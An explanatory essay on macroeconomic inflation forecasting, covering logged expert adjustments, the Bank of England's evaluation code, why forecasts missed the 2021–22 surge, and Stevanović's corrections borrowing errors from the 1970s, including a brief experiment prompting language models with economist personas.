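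Even a path that follows a rule can be hard to reproduce, because the rule may change. The Bank took future oil and gas prices from forward markets until August 2019, then assumed they would stay at their current level, and returned to forward prices in November 2022. Someone who reran a 2021 forecast with today's rule would get a different answer and might blame the model.

Even a complete record of a forecast may show another economist that the sample starts in 1997, but not how many other starting dates the forecaster tried first. A perfectly replicable forecast can therefore owe its past accuracy to a search that nobody else can see.

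### Records, parallel forecasts and code

The easiest remedy is to log each adjustment when staff make it. According to Franses's 2006 paper, the CPB has done this since 1999, keeping detailed minutes of why its experts changed the model's results. He argues that such logs preserve knowledge when people leave and allow a proper evaluation later. They also show which equations experts nearly always adjust.

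Franses would go further and write down in advance when an adjustment is allowed. If $M$ is the model's forecast and $\sigma$ is the usual variation in inflation, his rule gives the adjustment a weight of

$$S = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-\gamma\left(\frac{M}{\sigma}-c_1\right)\left(\frac{M}{\sigma}-c_2\right)\right]}$$

The weight is close to 0 when the forecast lies between two bounds and close to 1 when it is far outside them. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and bounds equivalent to inflation of 1 and 3 per cent ($c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 6$), a model forecast of 2 per cent gives a weight of 0.02, a forecast of 3.2 per cent gives 0.85, and a forecast of 5 per cent gives practically 1. The expert still decides what to add, but another person can check whether the conditions for adding it were met.

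Franses simulated several rules for adjusting the forecasts of a simple model of monthly US inflation. Adjusting every forecast gave the worst results, and small adjustments did better than large ones. The adjustments came from formulas, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well real experts adjust forecasts, but it gives forecasters a reason to record how often and how much they adjust.

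A log has limits too. An entry such as "raised by 0.3 because wage pressure seems strong" lets others regenerate the forecast, but it doesn't give them a rule they could apply to another year. Staff may also record the reason that sounds best instead of the one that persuaded them.

If a central bank published its model's forecast next to its final one, outsiders could subtract one from the other to measure the judgement, as Franses, Kranendonk and Lanser did for the Netherlands. A bank that uses many models would have to name the one to compare against before it knew the outcome. Otherwise it could later pick whichever model made its judgement look good. It would also have to publish a model forecast made without its own short-term forecasts, or both forecasts would contain some of the same judgement and the subtraction would miss it.

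In January 2026, the Bank of England released the code for its statistical evaluation methods as a free Python package. The package includes the tests of accuracy, bias and efficient use of information that the Bank applied to its forecasts of inflation, GDP growth, wages and unemployment. It comes with a dataset of about two million records. Outsiders can repeat the tests, apply them to another model or add new ones.

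This makes the evaluation reproducible, but not the forecasts. The package leaves out the more targeted economic analyses, such as the estimates of how much of an error came from the assumed paths. The tests also cannot regenerate the judgements that staff and committee members made in a particular quarter. The comparison with COMPASS measures the combined effect of those judgements and all the other models the Bank used, so an outsider who finds that the final forecast did worse than COMPASS cannot tell whether the judgements or another model was responsible.

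## Regime change: the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022

A forecaster's past accuracy is a good guide only while inflation keeps behaving as it did before. A regime change is a lasting change in that behaviour, which makes past relations a poor guide. A large shock, by contrast, can push inflation far from its usual level without changing where inflation settles or how quickly it gets there.

A simple autoregression shows the difference:

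$$\pi_t = \alpha + \rho\,\pi_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Without shocks, inflation settles at $\alpha/(1-\rho)$, which is 2 per cent when $\alpha = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$. A single shock of 4 points raises inflation from 2 to 6 per cent, and it then falls to 4, 3 and 2.5. If $\alpha$ rises permanently to 3 instead, inflation goes from 2 to 4, then to 5 and 5.5, and settles at 6. With ordinary noise added, a forecaster can't tell the two cases apart from the first two readings (6 and 4, or 4 and 5), but the later paths are far apart.

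Economists faced this problem at the start of 2022. US consumer prices had risen 7.0 per cent in the year to December 2021, and the Federal Reserve had underestimated inflation throughout the year. NIESR, a British research institute, left open in its note *US Inflation* (2022) whether the surge was temporary bad luck or the start of a long period of high inflation.

*Recovering from COVID*, by Stock and Watson, attributes the unusual behaviour of US economic activity after 2020 to a single shock closely connected to COVID deaths, and finds that its effects had largely disappeared by late 2022. This fits a large shock to a mostly unchanged system, but the finding concerns activity, not inflation. In spring 2026, with US inflation at 3.3 per cent and another oil shock under way, the blogger econjared was still discussing whether the change in inflation was permanent, in *Is Inflation Stuck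 In A Higher Gear For Good?*

### Forecasts for 2021

Neither expert judgement nor large data panels gave much warning of the surge. US consumer prices rose at an average annualised monthly rate of 6.93 per cent in 2021. Stevanović collected forecasts for that year from several sources, which updated them during the year.

| Source | First forecast in 2021 | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 2.48 (February) | 4.62 (November) | 3.89 |
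| Blue Chip consensus | 2.0 (January) | 4.6 (December) | 3.37 |
| Federal Reserve policymakers (PCE index) | 2.4 (March) | 5.3 (December) | 3.83 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.9 (February) | 3.4 (July) | 2.65 |
| Cleveland Fed nowcast | 1.51 (January) | 6.94 (December) | 4.49 |

The averages understate the failure because they include forecasts made late in the year, when most of the inflation had already happened. In January, the ten highest Blue Chip forecasts were on average only 0.8 points above the ten lowest, so hardly anyone on that panel expected close to 7 per cent. The policymakers did slightly better than the table suggests, because they forecast PCE inflation, which averaged 5.96 per cent. Their average error was therefore 2.1 points.

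Stevanović tested whether rich data would have helped by applying five machine-learning methods (ridge regression, the lasso, the elastic net, a random forest and a neural network) to FRED-MD as it stood in January 2021. Each method used four monthly values of each of about 128 series, plus eight common factors, for a total of more than 500 predictors. He estimated a separate equation for each month of 2021.

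The five methods' forecasts averaged 3.00 per cent. This was slightly closer to the outcome than the professional forecasters' February forecast of 2.48 per cent, but further from it than the 3.52 per cent Stevanović got from a small equation that used only past inflation. When he re-estimated the five methods each month with new data, their forecasts for the next few months rose from May onwards, but they still predicted a quick return to low inflation.

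### The history in the sample

Stevanović's small equation is an autoregression with one extra term, which lets part of last month's surprise $\varepsilon_{t-1}$ reverse:

$$y_t = \alpha + \rho\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t + \theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

Here $y_t$ is annualised monthly inflation. Using data from January 1960 to December 2020, he estimated $\alpha$ at 0.49 and $\rho$ at 0.86. Inflation therefore settles at $0.49/0.14$, or 3.5 per cent, and the forecasts for 2021 barely move from that level.

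He argues that this level averages two very different kinds of period. Only 96 of the 732 months fall between 1973 and 1980. If inflation averaged 8 per cent in those months and 3 per cent in the others, the overall average would be about 3.7 per cent. A forecast that returns to the overall average will be far too low in a year that resembles the 1970s. Adding series doesn't help, because a panel of 128 series still covers the same months.

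He thought the period used to estimate the model mattered more than the model's form. Different models estimated on the same sample gave average forecasts for 2021 of between 1.73 and 3.72 per cent, while the small equation estimated on the 1970s alone gave a forecast above 6 per cent.

One of his own results complicates this argument. A Markov-switching model has separate coefficients for low-inflation and high-inflation regimes, so the calm decades do not dilute its estimates from the turbulent 1970s. It still forecast only 3.29 per cent, because recent inflation had been low and the estimated probability of being in the high regime was therefore negligible. A model with drifting coefficients did even worse, at 1.73 per cent, because it adapted to the unusually low inflation of 2020.

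*A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap* (Goulet Coulombe, 2022) offers a possible counterexample. Its neural network, which has separate parts for inflation expectations and the output gap, captured the 2021 upswing out of sample. Goulet Coulombe concluded that traditional equations severely underestimate the effect of economic activity on inflation. This suggests that the right model form could have helped. However, he finished the first draft in October 2021, when much of the surge was already visible, so hindsight may have influenced the design.

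### Two corrections from the 1970s

The first correction adds old forecast errors to a new forecast. It is an intercept correction, like the 0.3 points in the earlier example of judgement, except that history determines its size:

1. Estimate the small equation on data up to January 1978.
2. Forecast each month from February 1978 to January 1979.
3. Subtract these forecasts from the actual figures to get twelve errors.
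4. Estimate the equation again on data up to December 2020 and forecast each month of 2021.
5. Add the first error to the forecast for January 2021, the second to February's, and so on.

For example, adding the third error, 5.08 percentage points, raises the forecast for March 2021 from 3.47 to 8.55 per cent. The twelve corrected forecasts average 6.83 per cent.

The second correction changes the whole equation:

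1. Estimate it only on the 96 months from January 1973 to December 1980. This raises $\alpha$ to 0.83 and $\rho$ to 0.90, so inflation now settles at about 8.3 per cent.
2. Start from the figures for December 2020 and run the equation forward twelve months.

The forecast starts at 4.40 per cent in January, climbs to 7.52 per cent in December and averages 6.19 per cent.

The table adds two variants. One averages the errors from all 96 starting months from 1973 to 1980. The other weights each month since 1960 by how closely its oil-price growth matched that of December 2020. The last column gives the RMSE implied by Stevanović's monthly forecasts.

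| Method | Average forecast for 2021 | RMSE over the 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Small equation, full sample | 3.52 | 4.3 |
| Machine-learning average | 3.00 | 4.9 |
| Adding the errors of 1978–79 | 6.83 | 3.3 |
| Adding average errors of 1973–80 | 5.00 | 3.2 |
| Re-estimating on 1973–80 | 6.19 | 2.4 |
| Weighting months by oil prices | 7.82 | 2.4 |
| Actual inflation | 6.93 | |

The first correction's average forecast was almost perfect because its monthly errors cancelled out. It was 5.4 points too low in June and 4.9 points too high in August. Re-estimation followed the individual months better, although its average was further off. Stevanović defends his focus on the average by arguing that policymakers in early 2021 mainly needed to know whether inflation would be high over the whole year.

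He repeated the exercise on eight other US price indexes, including core consumer prices and several producer price indexes. For every index, the most accurate forecast came from a method that borrows from the past, most often re-estimation on data from the 1970s. This is evidence that the result does not depend on using the CPI, but the indexes all went through the same surge, so they are not independent tests.

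### Was the analogy chosen with hindsight?

Stevanović writes that he applied the method in May 2021, with the 1970s as his reference, and got forecasts far above any others available. This reduces the risk that he chose the 1970s with hindsight, but the first large price increases had already appeared by then. The forecasts in the table use only data up to December 2020, so he also needs to show that a forecaster could have chosen the 1970s at that point.

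He points to three signs: loose monetary and fiscal policy, rapidly recovering oil prices, and disrupted supply chains. His evidence for the supply chain disruption is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Global Supply Chain Pressure Index, which he puts at 4.0 standard deviations above its average in December 2020. That figure seems to be wrong, since the monthly figures in Investment Wiki's *Supply Chain* give 1.68 for that month and do not pass 4 until November 2021. The bank's own blog, Liberty Street Economics, also dates the peak to the end of 2021 in *Global Supply Chain Pressure Index* (2023).

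Nobody could have consulted the index before January 2022, when the bank first presented it (New York Fed, 2022). Until then, a forecaster could have followed its components, such as container shipping rates and delivery times in business surveys. The post introducing the index (Liberty Street Economics, 2022) describes a dramatic rise during the winter of 2020. But the later figures show an even higher reading of 3.32 in April 2020, and inflation did not surge that year.

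The choice of episode is harder to defend. Stevanović picked the 1970s as the only postwar case that combined disrupted supply with prolonged inflation, but in December 2020 nobody knew that inflation would last. He considered the Korean War and 2008 as alternatives, but not the years just after the Second World War, which his data do not cover.

Many economists at the time preferred a comparison with the late 1940s. Rouse, Zhang and Tedeschi (2021), in *Historical Parallels to Today's Inflationary Episode*, reviewed six earlier inflation surges for the White House. They judged 1946–48 the best match because it also combined shortages with pent-up demand, and they thought inflation could fall quickly once supply recovered. Krugman (2021), in *The right history says don't panic about inflation*, agreed that the episode looked more like 1947 than 1979.

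A forecaster who took either of the two precedents literally would have predicted high inflation for 2021. The choice between them mattered more for 2022 and 2023, when their implications differed more. Inflation passed 20 per cent in 1947, partly because the government had removed price controls, and that surge ended after two years.

The exact dates also matter. If the forecaster takes the errors from 1974 or 1975 instead of 1978, the first correction gives negative inflation for 2021, because a recession had pulled inflation down. Starting points from September 1977 to April 1979 give between 6 and 8 per cent. Re-estimation is less sensitive to the dates, and 34 of 56 combinations of first and last year give between 5.5 and 8.5 per cent. The result also depends on the software. For the 1973 to 1980 window, one program gives 6.19 per cent and another 7.69, because they search for the best-fitting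 coefficients differently.

Stevanović's best reply is to test the method on another year. He took December 1978 as the starting point and used the first oil shock to forecast inflation in 1979, when it averaged 12.45 per cent.

| Method | Average forecast for 1979 |
|---|---|
| Small equation, all data since 1960 | 8.00 |
| Adding the errors of 1973 | 12.92 |
| Re-estimating on 1973–75 | 9.08 |
| Weighting months by oil prices | 7.71 |

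Adding old errors again worked very well on average. The oil-price version comes closest to choosing the precedent automatically, but it did worse than making no correction because oil prices were rising only moderately in late 1978.

But we already know that inflation surged in 1979, so a more demanding test would also include false alarms. Oil rose from about \$70 to over \$140 a barrel in the year to July 2008, yet US inflation stayed above 5 per cent for only two months. The supply-chain index rose substantially in 2011, after an earthquake in Japan and floods in Thailand, and no surge followed. A forecaster who expected a repeat of the 1970s each time would have predicted several surges that didn't happen.

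### Memories of the 1970s

Older people seem to have made a similar comparison informally. In the New York Fed's survey of households, the typical respondent over 60 expected inflation of 4.0 per cent in February 2021, compared with 3.0 per cent for those under 40. By the middle of the year, the older group expected close to 6 per cent and the younger group below 5. Stevanović attributes the difference to experience of high inflation. Older respondents were already giving answers about half a point higher before 2020, so they were partly right because they habitually expected more inflation, but the gap widened as prices began to rise.

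To test the effect of experience more directly, he asked two language models, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o, to forecast 2021 inflation in the role of an economist. One version of the prompt described a career that began in the early 1970s, another described one that began in the mid-2000s, and a third gave no history. All three included the same data. With the data available in January 2021, the "experienced" economist forecast 3.87 per cent and the "young" one 2.42 per cent.

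Both models were trained on text written after 2021, but Stevanović assumes that any leaked knowledge of the outcome raises every persona's forecast by the same amount, so it cancels out when he subtracts one forecast from another. This assumption may not hold, because a prompt that mentions the oil embargo and stagflation could lead a model to draw on later articles comparing 2021 with the 1970s.

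He replies that the gap between the personas shrank to 0.38 points by October, as one would expect if both were learning from new data. But by then the data already covered nine of the twelve months. For the remaining three, the experienced persona forecast 5.9, 5.5 and 5.2 per cent and the young one 4.6, 3.9 and 3.5, an average gap of 1.5 points, about the same as in January. The experiment therefore shows that describing a career to a language model changes its forecast, but it is weak evidence about how real economists learn.

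### Where the Bank of England's errors came from

Britain's surge was larger and came later. In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0 per cent at the end of the year and return to about 2 per cent by the end of 2023. Inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, and the forecast for the last quarter of that year was 8.2 percentage points too low. Bank staff later broke down this error by putting the actual paths of energy prices and other inputs into their models.

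| Source of the error | Approximate contribution (points) |
|---|---|
| Energy prices | 4 |
| Prices of other countries' exports, with their usual effect | 1 |
| Extra effect of those export prices in this episode | 2 |
| Everything else, on balance | 1 |

Wholesale gas prices rose by more than 600 per cent over 2021 and 2022. In August 2021 the Bank took its path for gas prices from financial markets, and by the third quarter of 2022 that path was 77 per cent too low. Extra data on the British economy would not have corrected the error, because the main cause was Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

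The extra 2 points for export prices are less certain than the rest because staff estimated them afterwards from how goods prices had moved, so the figure partly reflects the error it is meant to explain. Lloyd, Moreira and Zacek (2026), in *The second Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum*, note that the part of the errors not explained by the assumed paths may reflect faults in the model or effects that grow disproportionately with large shocks. The Bank's core models are linear, so they cannot represent such effects.

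Inflation after the peak is harder to explain as a large shock in an unchanged system. On average, inflation was nearly 2 percentage points higher than forecast two years earlier, and wage growth was nearly 3 points higher. Energy prices don't explain this, because they fell faster than the Bank had assumed in its forecasts from November 2021 to August 2022, which should have made inflation lower than expected.

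The Bank's main explanation is that high inflation raised expected inflation and wages, which then raised prices again. In one model, this effect was almost 1 percentage point in late 2023. These second-round effects could be the slow aftermath of a shock, but the Bank also thinks workers and firms may have permanently changed how they set wages and prices, which would be a regime change. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart after so few years.

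The Bank finds that policymakers' upward adjustments for persistent inflation reduced the forecast errors on average, but does not report by how much. Policymakers made these adjustments after the surge had shown that the models, at their usual pace, brought inflation back down too quickly.

### What more data and judgement could have added

More series could have helped forecasters recognise the surge earlier and estimate its size as it happened. Shipping rates and delivery times showed disruption before it reached consumer prices, and Pesaran and Smith found that foreign inflation would have improved short-term forecasts for Britain. Individual price quotes also became useful after 2020. Chen and colleagues found that the useful information came from the typical size of price changes and from unusually large changes, while the share of prices that had changed added almost nothing. But the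 weight on the price quotes in their combined forecast peaked only in 2023, after inflation had begun to fall.

Adding more indicators could not have given forecasters more examples of high inflation or revealed a war that had not started. It also could not have settled how to interpret the series they already had. For example, the US money stock had grown by about 25 per cent. Stevanović's "experienced" persona treated this as a strong warning, while the "young" one dismissed it because money growth had not predicted inflation after 2008. Each interpretation was consistent with the data from that persona's career.

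Government spending is the clearest case where judgement could have helped before the surge, because forecasters knew the size of the stimulus packages announced in 2020. *How We Missed the Inflation Surge* (2024) found that advanced economies with larger packages tended to have larger errors in forecasts of core inflation in 2021, although the result depends on a few large economies. Joseph Gagnon, an economist who warned of inflation, told the Mercatus Center that he had foreseen the effect of the fiscal expansion but not the other two causes, the disruption from COVID and the war.

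This does not mean that forecasters should have relied more on judgement in general, because most of the professional forecasts that failed in 2021 already contained plenty of it. Furman (2022), a former White House economist, blamed the failure partly on economists not taking their models seriously enough. Forecasters who revise in small steps, a habit Bernanke criticised at the Bank of England, would also have been slow to act on a correct hunch.

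A forecaster could have improved on the consensus without being certain that the 1970s were returning. Suppose that in December 2020 someone gave a repeat of 1978–79 a one-in-three chance and otherwise relied on the small equation. The full correction adds 3.3 points, so a third of it raises the forecast from 3.5 to 4.6 per cent. That is still 2.3 points below actual inflation, but much closer than any of the first forecasts that the surveys and official bodies made in 2021.
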